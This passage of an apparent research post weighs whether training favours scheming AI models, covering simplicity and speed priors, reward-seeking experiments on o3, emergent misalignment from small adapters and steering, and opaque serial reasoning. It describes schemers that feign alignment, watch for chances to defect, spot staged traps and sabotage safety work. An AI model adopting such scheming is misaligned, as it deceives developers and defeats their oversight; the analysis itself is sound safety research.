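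Both writers cite research by Chris Mingard and colleagues as evidence for an independent bias. Some of this work compares gradient descent, the usual way to find a network that fits the data, with repeatedly drawing all the weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit. As Hubinger describes the results, the two methods have a fairly similar probability of arriving at a particular solution. Much of the inductive bias would then come from how random weights translate into functions, and little from the path gradient descent takes.

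The remaining question is whether random weights favour simple functions. Mingard connects this with a theoretical result called the Levin bound. As Carlsmith summarises it, the probability P(f) that random weights implement a function f obeys

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant that doesn't depend on f. The probability of a function therefore has a ceiling that halves with each extra bit of complexity. Carlsmith suspects that this result is close to trivial. Given any distribution over functions, one can write a code that uses short strings for the likely ones, so likely functions automatically count as simple. Mingard disputes this, and Carlsmith leaves the question open.

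The experiments are more informative, because they measure simplicity independently of the network. One experiment used a small network that maps several binary inputs to one binary output, and measured the simplicity of each function by the Lempel–Ziv complexity of its list of outputs. This complexity is low when a standard compression method can shorten the list a lot. Simpler functions were more probable when the weights were chosen at random.

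This is good evidence of a broad bias towards simple functions, but it doesn't show how training treats small differences between goals. The experiment compared complete functions of a few bits. A schemer and a sincere model compute far more complicated functions and give the same outputs throughout training. To apply the result to them, one has to assume the bias is still sensitive to a difference of a few dozen bits in one part of a very large network.

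A bias towards simplicity may also be less useful for goals than for beliefs. Hubinger thinks simple models generalise well because the real world follows simple patterns. Carlsmith points out that this explains why models would learn simple beliefs, since beliefs can match the truth, but that there is usually no "true goal" for a simple goal to match. Training might still apply the same bias to both, just as a person who likes simple scientific theories might also prefer a simple morality.

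If training selects strongly for simple goals, it should often produce schemers with strange goals. Carlsmith's example is a model trained to collect gold coins. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model with a detailed understanding of physics. Then a strong enough bias towards simplicity should produce a schemer that wants hydrogen, whatever route training takes and even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith finds this implausible, and in most stories about schemers, their goals are related to their training, such as getting gold for all time.

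One could avoid the strange prediction by supposing that concepts that were important in training are easier to turn into goals. But the developers' objective and the reward were important in training too, so the same would hold for the goals of the sincere model and the reward-seeker. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, the model also has less reason to scheme. A schemer behaves well partly to protect its goal from being changed, and good behaviour won't protect a goal that could be replaced by a simpler one.

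Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that if counting possible models could show that schemers are likely, it could equally show that neural networks never generalise. For example, a yes-or-no function of ten bits has 1,024 possible inputs. If a network trains on half of them, 2^512 functions fit the training data, and only one gives the right answer for every other input. Networks nevertheless often generalise well, so the number of models of each kind is a poor guide to what training produces.

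This is a strong objection to inferring schemers from the number of goals they could have. It is a much weaker objection to the argument from description length, because a bias towards simple functions is one of the leading explanations of why networks generalise. Another objection from Belrose and Pope does apply to description length. They doubt that a trained network has a separate slot for its goal, and prefer to think of goals as patterns in what the whole network does. If they are right, L(goal) is not a separate term that training could reduce without changing the rest of the model. Hubinger's equation would then rest on a false assumption, as would any estimate of how long a pointer is.

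### Which motives spread in reinforcement learning?

Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning. A grader, often automated, scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Researchers can observe which motives become stronger during training instead of inferring this from description lengths.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. A model whose goal is high scores behaves the same as one that shares its developers' goals, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. So Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs about the grader by fine-tuning two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the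 grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If the claims had been in a prompt instead, the models might have suspected a test or not believed the claims.

Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing tasks | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
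|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The effect also appeared with trivial preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, so training had made the models more responsive to graders in particular.

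Højmark and colleagues suggest that this happens because working out what the grader wants is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. *Physics of RL* turns the same idea into a simple mathematical model, in which each attempt at a task either does or doesn't involve reasoning about reward. The model builds on the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. In its basic form, if p is the share of attempts with such reasoning, and r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards with and without it, then

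dp/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

The odds p/(1 − p) grow exponentially as long as reasoning about reward earns more. *Physics of RL* adds that both kinds of attempt improve with practice, possibly at different speeds, and that what a model learns in one environment can transfer to others. Reasoning about reward may start out rare and still take over if the model is better at it early on or improves at it quickly. More varied training favors reasoning about reward when that skill transfers at least as well as task-specific skills. In the simulations, training on more environments could offset a lower starting probability. The paper calls several of its simplifications unrealistic, and nobody has yet checked its theoretical model against real training runs.

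Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a more formal, quantitative account of the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research tested this framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, across reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

In the explanation that Højmark and colleagues suggest, and in *Physics of RL*, a motive spreads mainly because it earns reward in many different situations, and the length of its description has no direct role. Description length could still matter through the motive's starting probability. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise makes a motive's final likelihood depend on implicit priors as well as on selection. But the starting probability in *Physics of RL* is how often the model already reasons in a certain way before reinforcement learning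 begins, which for a language model must depend heavily on the text it learned from. A kind of reasoning that appears in one attempt out of a thousand starts about 10 bits behind one that appears in every attempt, whether the goal it serves is simple or complicated.

Starting probabilities matter most when two motives earn the same reward, because r₁ − r₀ in the replicator equation is then zero and the odds never change. An ideal schemer and an ideal sincere model earn the same reward, since both behave perfectly in training. A small bias towards simple goals could therefore determine which one training produces, but so could any other small difference, such as the extra reasoning a schemer has to do.

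The o3 results can't show which of the two is favoured by training. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it wants the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A schemer would also follow the grader, as long as it expected its grade to affect its future. The behaviour that the late version of o3 had learned would be equally useful to a model with almost any long-term goal, simple or complicated, and to a model with none.

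## How could the cost of turning a known concept into a goal be measured?

A pointer of the kind Carlsmith describes would take about 50 bits, while the weights of a linear probe take about 80,000 bits. Neither figure comes from a network whose behaviour changed. A probe leaves the network unchanged, so it can't be used to measure how large a change would make a concept guide the network's behaviour. Fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on new data, does change the network, and researchers have measured how small that change can be.

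### How few numbers are enough?

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did this by restricting what fine-tuning could adjust. Let θ₀ be all the weights of a pretrained model. Instead of adjusting each weight separately, they adjusted a short list of d numbers, v, and used a fixed random map P to spread it over the whole network:

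θ = θ₀ + P(v)

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that gives a satisfactory result, which they defined as 90% of the score from fine-tuning all the weights. They estimated it for several models on two tasks: judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and judging whether two questions do.

| Model | Sentences | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
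| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

These models have hundreds of millions of weights, yet a few hundred or a few thousand numbers were enough. Larger models generally needed fewer. When Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a new RoBERTa-Base from scratch, the intrinsic dimension d of later tasks kept falling as pretraining went on. They interpret d as the description length of a task for someone who already has the pretrained model. That person needs only v and the random seed for P, which take up less than a kilobyte when v has 207 numbers. The repurposing cost is likewise a description length, but for a goal instead of a task.

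Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the number much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems to adjust just 13 parameters (208 bits), which raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for example towards longer answers. The gain may be smaller than it looks, since the paper also lists a score of 88.2%, taken from earlier work, for the model before this training.

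Any change that succeeds gives an upper bound on the number of bits needed, because a shorter description might also work. If B bits are enough to make a model pursue what its developers want, a schemer can save at most B bits by having a simpler goal. The 208 bits also suggest that changing behaviour doesn't require specifying a new weight for every activation, as a probe does. But solving mathematics problems is a skill, and nobody has shown that 208 bits can install a goal. Even if they could, a schemer might still save up to 208 bits, which would make training up to 2^208 times more likely to find it if each bit halves the probability that training finds a model.

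The bound also depends heavily on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers on written solutions instead of rewards, accuracy reached only 83%. They estimate that training on written solutions requires changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit per attempt, whereas a written solution contains many details that don't matter, and nothing marks those details as irrelevant.

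How much a model can improve by adjusting only a few numbers is hard to measure with a single training method, which can underestimate the gain. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, kept almost the same design but replaced reinforcement learning with a procedure that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next values to try. With two adjustable numbers, Qwen2.5-7B gained 4.9 percentage points more on the school problems than it did with reinforcement learning, averaged over sampled answers. The difference was small for most of the other models.

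### Low-rank adapters and emergent misalignment

The most common way to make a small change is a low-rank adapter, often called LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + (α/r)·B·A

A has r rows, B has r columns, and α sets the strength of the change. The number r is the rank. At rank 1, A is a single row a and B a single column b, so the effect on activations h is

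W_new·h = W·h + α(a·h)b

A rank-1 adapter computes the weighted sum a·h, as a linear probe does, and then adds the direction b in proportion to that sum, which affects everything the network computes afterwards. The adapter is therefore roughly a probe whose output feeds into the rest of the network, and this makes it a better model of repurposing than a probe alone. For a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, the adapter has 20,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 100 million in the full matrix.

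In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how many bits an adapter can hold. They trained adapters to memorise random sequences, which contain no patterns, so any improvement in prediction has to come from stored information. Adapters held 2 to 3.4 bits per adjustable number, and rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models held 2 to 2.5. At the rank-1 rate, the adapter with 20,000 numbers could hold 40,000 to 50,000 bits. This is a rough ceiling on what training can store in it, and a goal might need far less. The ceiling also depends on where the adapter is. In a small model, adapters on feed-forward steps held about 50% more than adapters of nearly the same size on attention steps.

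Small adapters can change a model's behaviour far beyond the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues showed in the same year that a single rank-1 adapter could produce the effect. Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction from a rank-1 fine-tune, used it to steer the original model, and removed the direction from that fine-tune and two others.

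Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a dataset of risky financial advice. They then tried to switch the model back and forth. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign it, and it then seemed to resist a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. How easy it seems to change a model's values in one direction can thus depend on something as superficial as answer length.

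A larger adapter can also produce fewer misaligned answers than a smaller one, contrary to what we might expect. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained adapters of different ranks for Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then asked the models unrelated questions. At rank 1, 10.4% of the answers were coherent and misaligned. The share fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 0.34%, averaged over four runs.

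Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to build a separate circuit for insecure code, so it amplifies a misaligned persona that the model already has. The evidence for this explanation is limited. They trained only one adapter per rank, the larger adapters fitted the training data better, and the pattern did not appear in the 14- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the model. When the training data was bad medical advice, fine-tuning all the weights did produce broad misalignment, in about 22% of answers.

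Other evidence indicates that the persona exists before fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that steers the model strongly towards misalignment. In the pretraining text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text related to similar features in open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

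I think the most serious problem with using these adapters to estimate how much it takes to turn a known concept into a goal is that the model may already be able to imitate a character who has that goal. A model trained on a lot of fiction can imitate a villain, including the villain's motives and manner of speaking, so a small adapter may only have to select that character. Making the model pursue an arbitrary concept that no familiar character cares about could take a much larger change, even if the concept is simple.

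The results also show that training doesn't always make the smallest change. Fine-tuning all the weights could have made the same change as the rank-1 adapter, since it can adjust everything the adapter can, but on the insecure code it found a different solution. One solution fit the training data better than the other, so this comparison can't isolate the network's inductive bias.

### Steering vectors

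Steering changes behaviour without changing any weights. Earlier examples steered along a probe's direction, but one can also take the direction from a fine-tuned model. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, ran an original model and a version fine-tuned on insecure code on the same prompts, and averaged the difference between their activations at each layer:

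v_l = average of (h_l in the fine-tuned model − h_l in the original model)

They then added a multiple of v_l to the activations of the original model, Qwen3.5-27B. The model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of harmful request they tested, and did so more often overall than the fine-tuned model. Increasing the strength of the vector raised the rate at first, but very strong steering made the output incoherent and the rate declined. Vetter and colleagues got up to 62% misaligned answers by steering a single feature.

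A steering vector has one number per activation, about as many as a linear probe. It shows that a direction influences behaviour, but not that so few numbers are enough to install a goal. The effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. Adding v_l to a constant term in the layer would make the effect permanent, but the same vector would still be added for every input. A model with a goal chooses different actions in different circumstances to reach the same result. If its usual route to gold coins is blocked, it looks for another. Harmful answers to a list of requests do not show that a model would persist in this way.

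Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a trained model can have the opposite effect from steering during training. In a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, removing the persona direction from the activations cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%. But steering a model away from that direction throughout training raised misaligned answers from 19% to about 28%. Training apparently produced the behaviour through another mechanism. The influence of a direction on a finished model is therefore a poor guide to how easily training can install or prevent a goal.

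A model's behaviour can also change a lot while its representation of a relevant concept stays much the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model along an honesty direction extracted before this training raised its honesty score above its original level. A probe for honesty might therefore give similar readings before and after the fine-tuning, even though the model had become less honest.

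### The code length of fine-tuning data

Voita and Titov's online code measures how many bits it takes to send labels while a probe learns from them. One can apply the same method to a whole pretrained model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a measure of this kind to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. Let ℓ_i be the model's penalty, in bits, on example i just before it trains on that example. Let L be the average penalty of the finished model on new examples. Then for n examples,

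excess description length = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_n) − n·L

Suppose we fine-tune a model on 1,000 yes-or-no answers. It guesses at chance on the first 100, for a penalty of 1 bit each. The penalty averages 0.4 bits on the next 100 and 0.1 bits on the other 800. The finished model also averages 0.1 bits on new examples. Sending the answers takes 100 + 40 + 80 = 220 bits. Of these, 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits are uncertainty that remains after training, so the excess is 120 bits. If the labels are random, the model has nothing general to learn and the expected excess is zero.

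This measure is attractive because it gives an answer in bits without counting parameters. It is also connected to inductive bias. An ideal Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every possible rule. If it gives the correct rule a probability of 1 in 1,024, its excess penalty while learning the rule is at most log2(1,024) = 10 bits on average. A rule that starts with a lower probability can take more bits to learn. Neural networks aren't ideal Bayesian learners, but if one goal consistently took more bits than another under the same training, this would be some evidence that training is biased against the first.

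Donoway and colleagues prove that the number of bits still depends on the training algorithm. For example, a higher learning rate could reduce the final penalty but increase the penalties along the way. Learning the format of the answers also adds to the total, so a researcher has to separate this from learning what the answers should be. Donoway and colleagues support their account with proofs and toy models, but it doesn't deal with goals.

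Another problem, particularly for goals, is that the code counts the bits in the answers but assumes that the receiver already has the questions. If every question in the training data is about gold coins, the questions alone show what the training is about, and the code doesn't count that information. The 220 bits are an upper bound on the description of the change only for someone who already has the questions and the training procedure. Even then, the excess of 120 bits isn't a strict bound, because the receiver needs all 220 to reproduce the same model.

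### What would a fair comparison look like?

The simplicity argument depends on how much the cost differs between goals, so measuring the cost of a single change can't settle it. A fair experiment could use a language model that runs a simulated shop and could aim for satisfied customers, profit, a large stock of gold coins, or a high score from its grader.

1. Check that the model already has all four concepts. It should predict each quantity correctly in unfamiliar situations, and probes should read them about equally well. Otherwise the measured cost would include teaching the concept.
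2. Write situations in which the same actions are best for all four goals, and add a smaller set in which the goals require different actions. Use the same situations for every goal, so that only the rewards differ and the questions can't reveal the goal.
3. Fine-tune separate copies of the model towards each goal, with adapters of many sizes, several random seeds and more than one training method. Record the smallest adapter that reaches a common standard, and the excess description length.
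4. Test what each copy pursues in new situations that call for new methods. If a copy comes to believe that a different action now leads to gold coins, it should switch to that action if coins are its goal, but not if it has only learned a habit.
5. Train further copies only on situations where all four goals agree, and count how often each goal results.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models in which they had planted preferences before they used it to test o3 by changing its beliefs. The experiment should also include short-term and long-term versions of each goal, since only a long-term goal gives a model a reason to scheme.

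Adapter sizes are too coarse to measure small differences, so the copies trained on ambiguous situations are important. In Carlsmith's illustration, the schemer's goal is 7 bits shorter than the developers' goal, while a single number in an adapter usually takes 16 bits to store. But if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, a 7-bit advantage would make nearly all of a few dozen training runs end with the same goal, and researchers could see this without measuring bits. If the goals appeared about equally often, a strong bias between them would be unlikely.

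No published study appears to have made this whole comparison, but *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) makes part of it. It fine-tunes the same models towards each of two opposing cultural values with matched methods, and varies the strength of the training. It measures how far each model leans towards the trained value, and how well the model can still adopt the opposite one when instructed. It doesn't measure how many bits or adjustable numbers it takes to train a model towards each value.

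The closest experiment on goals uses much simpler agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained networks to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. During training, an agent that seeks red objects behaves the same as one that seeks crosses. Brown and Young then tested 108 agents in mazes with two objects, including some the agents had never seen, and recorded which object each agent reached first. The tests covered 276 pairs of objects. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object, fitted on some of the pairs, predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the held-out pairs.

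The agents' choices generally depended more on shape than colour, so training favoured some goals over others that earned the same reward. This is good evidence that such biases exist, but not that they depend on description length. The networks learned to see while learning what to pursue, so training may have favoured shape because it was easier to learn to recognise. A language model in the shop experiment would already have all the concepts.

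Training history also mattered. Agents that learned to pursue one object and then trained on another often kept valuing features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second object's new feature much less. How hard it is to install a goal may therefore depend on which goals a model already has, as well as on which concepts it knows.

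## What does the speed argument against schemers need?

A schemer's goal may take fewer bits to specify than a sincere model's, but according to the speed argument, training disfavours schemers because they do extra reasoning. For this argument to succeed, a schemer must use noticeably more computation in total to choose its actions than a sincere model does. Training must also penalise the extra computation more than it favours the simpler goal.

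### What extra reasoning does a schemer do?

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds:

- Deciding to play along. The model has to get from "I want this in the long run" to "I should do well in training", using what it knows about how training treats models that do well.
- Checking for chances to defect. It has to do this often and accurately enough, even though its developers may stage fake opportunities to catch it.
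- Early undermining, which is optional. The model might put backdoors in code or do deliberately poor safety research, and then it has to keep its cover story consistent.

The people most worried about schemers tend to expect the reasoning that scheming requires to be easy. Carlsmith finds that plausible for deciding to play along, but less plausible for checking whether it is time to stop. He compares this to judging whether to start a coup in a police state that constantly sets traps and controls much of what its citizens can find out. A schemer gives its developers time to make AI safer if it waits too long, but does worse at its task if it thinks too much about escaping.

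Early undermining probably takes the most reasoning. A spy on the Manhattan Project who only pretended to be loyal could act just like a loyal colleague, but a saboteur could not. A schemer can avoid this reasoning by behaving perfectly until a very good opportunity comes along. In the meantime, it is less dangerous and may even help its developers with safety research.

Carlsmith also considers a more speculative disadvantage. He imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years, one to earn money for paperclips and the other out of love for stacking bricks. The second may develop better habits and tastes for the job. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this argument.

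### Ten steps out of 10,000

To estimate the cost of deciding to play along, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 serial steps on each input. Suppose the decision takes ten steps, and the model starts working towards reward only afterwards:

10 / 10,000 = 0.1% of the serial steps

Carlsmith earlier estimated that a simpler goal saves at most about a millionth of the model's parameters, or 0.0001%. The extra computation that scheming requires is 1,000 times larger as a percentage, so Carlsmith guesses that it outweighs the saving. With the lower estimate of 50 parameters out of a trillion, the extra computation would be 20 million times larger than the saving.

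But these are percentages of different things, and there is no agreed exchange rate between serial steps and parameters. On Levin's measure, for example, doubling the running time costs one bit. Running 0.1% longer then costs log2(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits. Here are the results of two possible exchange rates, using the illustration in which a schemer's goal is 7 bits shorter than the developers' goal:

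| Exchange rate | Cost of extra reasoning | Saving from simpler goal | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages count equally | 0.1% | 0.0001% | Sincere model |
| Levin's measure | 0.0014 bits | 7 bits | Schemer |

On Levin's measure, the schemer's saving of 7 bits would offset a running time up to 128 times as long. There is no good evidence that training follows either exchange rate. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", and says that both differences could be too small to matter relative to the noise. How much written reasoning developers allow a model, or how early they stop training, could easily matter more.

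The 0.1% is also a share of the serial steps, not of all the computation. A network does a lot of work in parallel at each step. If the decision used 1% of the network at each of the ten steps, it would take 0.001% of the operations.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a step. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts each basic operation on one or two numbers as a step. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of these steps between points where people can read what the model is doing, such as the words it writes. A neuron with four inputs takes four steps: one to multiply the inputs by their weights, two to add the results in pairs, and one to apply a ReLU. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds on this depth range from 4,490 to 11,662 steps per forward pass.

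The largest bound is close to Carlsmith's 10,000, but the two kinds of step aren't comparable. A neuron with 4,096 inputs takes 1 + 12 + 1 = 14 of these basic operations, so ten aren't enough to compute one neuron. If each step of reasoning takes a whole layer, ten steps use 1% of Carlsmith's 1,000 layers, or 12.5% of a model with 80 layers. The same reasoning can therefore take up a share of the model's serial computation more than a hundred times larger than Carlsmith estimated.

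### The cost of a policy

The quantity the speed argument needs is a difference between two policies:

added cost = C(schemer) − C(sincere model)

where C is the average computation per training input. The cost of a single concept matters only if one of the models computes the concept and the other doesn't.

For example, a linear probe that reads the concept "I am in training" doesn't measure how much computation the model needs to form the concept or decide what to do about it. The concept may also add nothing to the difference in computation between a schemer and a sincere model, because the sincere model may compute it too. Probes could distinguish tests from real use even in base models.

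How much the schemer adds also depends on which sincere model we compare it with. Hubinger's three kinds of model differ in what their weights store and what they have to work out when they run:

| Model | Stored goal | Worked out on each run, besides how to do the task |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The whole training objective | Nothing more |
| Corrigibly aligned | A reference to what the developers want | What the developers want |
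| Schemer | A simple long-term goal | Why to play along, what training rewards, whether to defect |

The internally aligned model has the largest speed advantage over the schemer, but its goal has the longest description. The corrigibly aligned model's goal has a shorter description, but the model works out the details of the objective on each run, as the schemer does. The schemer's only extra computation is then its reasoning about why to play along and its checks. It would be a mistake to use the corrigibly aligned model to show that sincere goals are simple and then the internally aligned model to show that sincere models are fast.

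A schemer may be able to reuse still more of the work it does for its task. A model that carries out long tasks already has to predict the consequences of its actions and notice who is monitoring them, and both would also help it look for chances to defect. It could also do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task, a possibility Carlsmith credits to Ryan Greenblatt. This reasoning only has to finish before the model acts, so it might not delay the task, although it would still use some of the network's units.

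### Storing the conclusion

A schemer could also store its conclusion instead of repeating the reasoning. The conclusion "do well in training" is easy to store because it stays the same from task to task. But whether now is a good time to defect depends on the situation, so the model has to keep checking.

If the weights store the conclusion, the model needs less running time but a longer description. The stored rule adds to m in the earlier inequality q > s + m, and could cancel the reduction in description length from the simpler goal. Carlsmith adds that once a stored rule produces good behaviour, training might keep the rule and remove the goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

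A transformer can also cache a conclusion in its activations while it processes a single text, because attention lets later tokens use what the network computed for earlier ones. If the model computes the decision to play along by layer 30 while processing the instructions, attention can retrieve that decision at every later token from layer 31 onwards. This requires some attention circuitry, but the model doesn't have to repeat the ten steps for every token.

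Memory that lasts from one training episode to the next would further reduce the extra computation per episode. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a blog post that mostly defends the speed argument, concedes that there may then be no effective penalty on thinking time. A model that deliberates for 1,000 steps once and uses the result in a million episodes spends an average of a thousandth of a step per episode on that deliberation. Carlsmith replies that writing a conclusion into memory is similar to storing it in parameters, though there may be important differences.

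### Is a bias towards speed uncompetitive?

A bias towards programs that run quickly is often called a speed prior. The name goes back at least to Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002), whose subtitle calls it "a new simplicity measure", so the terminology mixes speed with simplicity.

Hubinger agrees that a bias towards speed disfavours schemers, but argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that such a bias is "extremely uncompetitive". Developers build bigger models because the extra computation lets training find simpler algorithms that perform better. The simple patterns that Hubinger expects in real-world data aren't necessarily quick to compute.

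Hubinger's other evidence is double descent. As a model gets larger, its error on new data falls, rises to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again. In a translation experiment Hubinger cites, the smallest models that fit the training data had the worst error on new data. If the smallest model is also the fastest, choosing models for speed seems to be the worst possible policy.

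But the experiment varied the size of the models' internal representation, and Hubinger measures size by counting parameters. In a standard transformer, more parameters mean more operations per token, but not necessarily many more serial steps, which Carlsmith's estimate counts. Doubling the width of a layer doubles the number of inputs to each sum, and adding twice as many numbers in pairs takes only one more step.

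The number of parameters is also one of the two meanings of simplicity that Carlsmith distinguishes, so one could cite the same curve as evidence that a bias towards simplicity in this sense generalises badly. To separate the effects of speed and simplicity, researchers would have to vary running time while keeping the number of parameters fixed, for example by applying the same layer ten times instead of once.

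The experiment also compares networks of different sizes, whereas the speed argument could apply within a single large network, with training favoring policies that use less of its capacity. Another objection, which Carlsmith attributes to Rohin Shah, is that current models don't fit their training data. If so, they are not at the size where double descent predicts the worst results.

Hubinger regards double descent as evidence about inductive biases, not as the problem itself, and predicts that it would disappear if researchers could make models available to training in order of simplicity instead of size. That result in Hubinger's proposed test would support the view that simplicity generalises well, but it wouldn't show how much harm a mild preference for speed does.

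### Speed and simplicity together

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a mild preference for speed is realistic and is enough to disfavour schemers. Developers with limited budgets already have a reason to keep running times short, because if each training episode takes twice as long, they can run only half as many.

The post compares an honest model that quickly finds what its developers want with a schemer that has a simpler goal but has to work out its strategy in every episode. Let L be description length, T the number of steps per episode, and λ the number of bits that one extra step counts for. Training then favours the honest model if

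λ(T_schemer − T_honest) > L_honest − L_schemer

With ten extra steps and a saving of 50 bits, λ has to be more than 5 bits per step. Levin's measure gives about 0.00014 bits per step for a model that runs for 10,000 steps, which is roughly 35,000 times too low.

The post suggests that the real exchange rate favours honesty, because storing a fact should usually take fewer resources than rediscovering it, though it calls this intuition vague. A model that searches for a fact also has to consider many wrong answers. The post's evidence comes from chess programs, where making up for a few years of human improvements to the search rules takes an exponential increase in computing power. This supports the idea that stored knowledge can save a lot of searching, but a model may need very little search to work out "play along so as to get more gold coins later".

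It also describes a schemer that stores the developers' objective and switches to its own goal only after seeing something that could never appear in training, such as the factors of a particular enormous number. This model is fast, but it has to store the extra test on top of the honest model's method. That makes it slightly slower and more complex than the honest model, so neither a speed bias nor a simplicity bias would favour it.

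The post proposes strengthening the preference for speed by starting training with very little thinking time and adding a little more only when the model can't do the task. An honest model should succeed first, because a schemer needs time to scheme as well as to do the task. The increases would have to be very small, though. If scheming takes 0.1% of the steps, adding one layer to an 80-layer model adds more than twelve times the steps a schemer needs for scheming. A limit set by the hardest tasks also leaves plenty of spare time on easy ones.

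*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes the hope that a strict limit would "squeeze out" deceptive reasoning. A more basic objection to this hope is that, with large enough models and varied enough tasks, both speed and simplicity may favour systems that learn or search while they run. Such a system might acquire a goal of its own, even if each of its steps is efficient. A commenter on the other post raises the same doubt as Belrose and Pope, that a model may not store its goal separately. The post's author replies that the argument gets stronger if goals are large collections of habits, because these take up more space.

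Developers could also make scheming itself harder. Carlsmith suggests more time pressure, less computing power and more sophisticated traps. Better traps mainly add to the schemer's work, since a sincere model doesn't search for chances to defect. But tight limits on time and computing power also make sincere models less capable.

### How much can a model reason without writing?

Carlsmith made the estimate for a model that answers in a single forward pass. Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, measured how much reasoning models can do that way. The models had to answer easy mathematics problems immediately, without a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in late 2025, had a time horizon of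 3.5 minutes, and the time horizon of the best models had been doubling about every nine months. If that trend continued another year, it would reach about nine minutes.

An AI model estimated the human times, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a model that can do several minutes' worth of human mathematics without writing out any steps could probably also work out that good behaviour now serves its goal later. The results are less informative about checking for chances to defect, because a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a schemer has to notice an opportunity unprompted and judge whether it is a trap.

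Models have not become much deeper over the same period. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) found that the depth of openly available models has grown slowly in recent years and mostly follows the number of layers. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Models therefore seem to have learned to do more reasoning in a similar number of serial steps. If so, scheming could take up a smaller share of a forward pass as models improve, even if they get no deeper.

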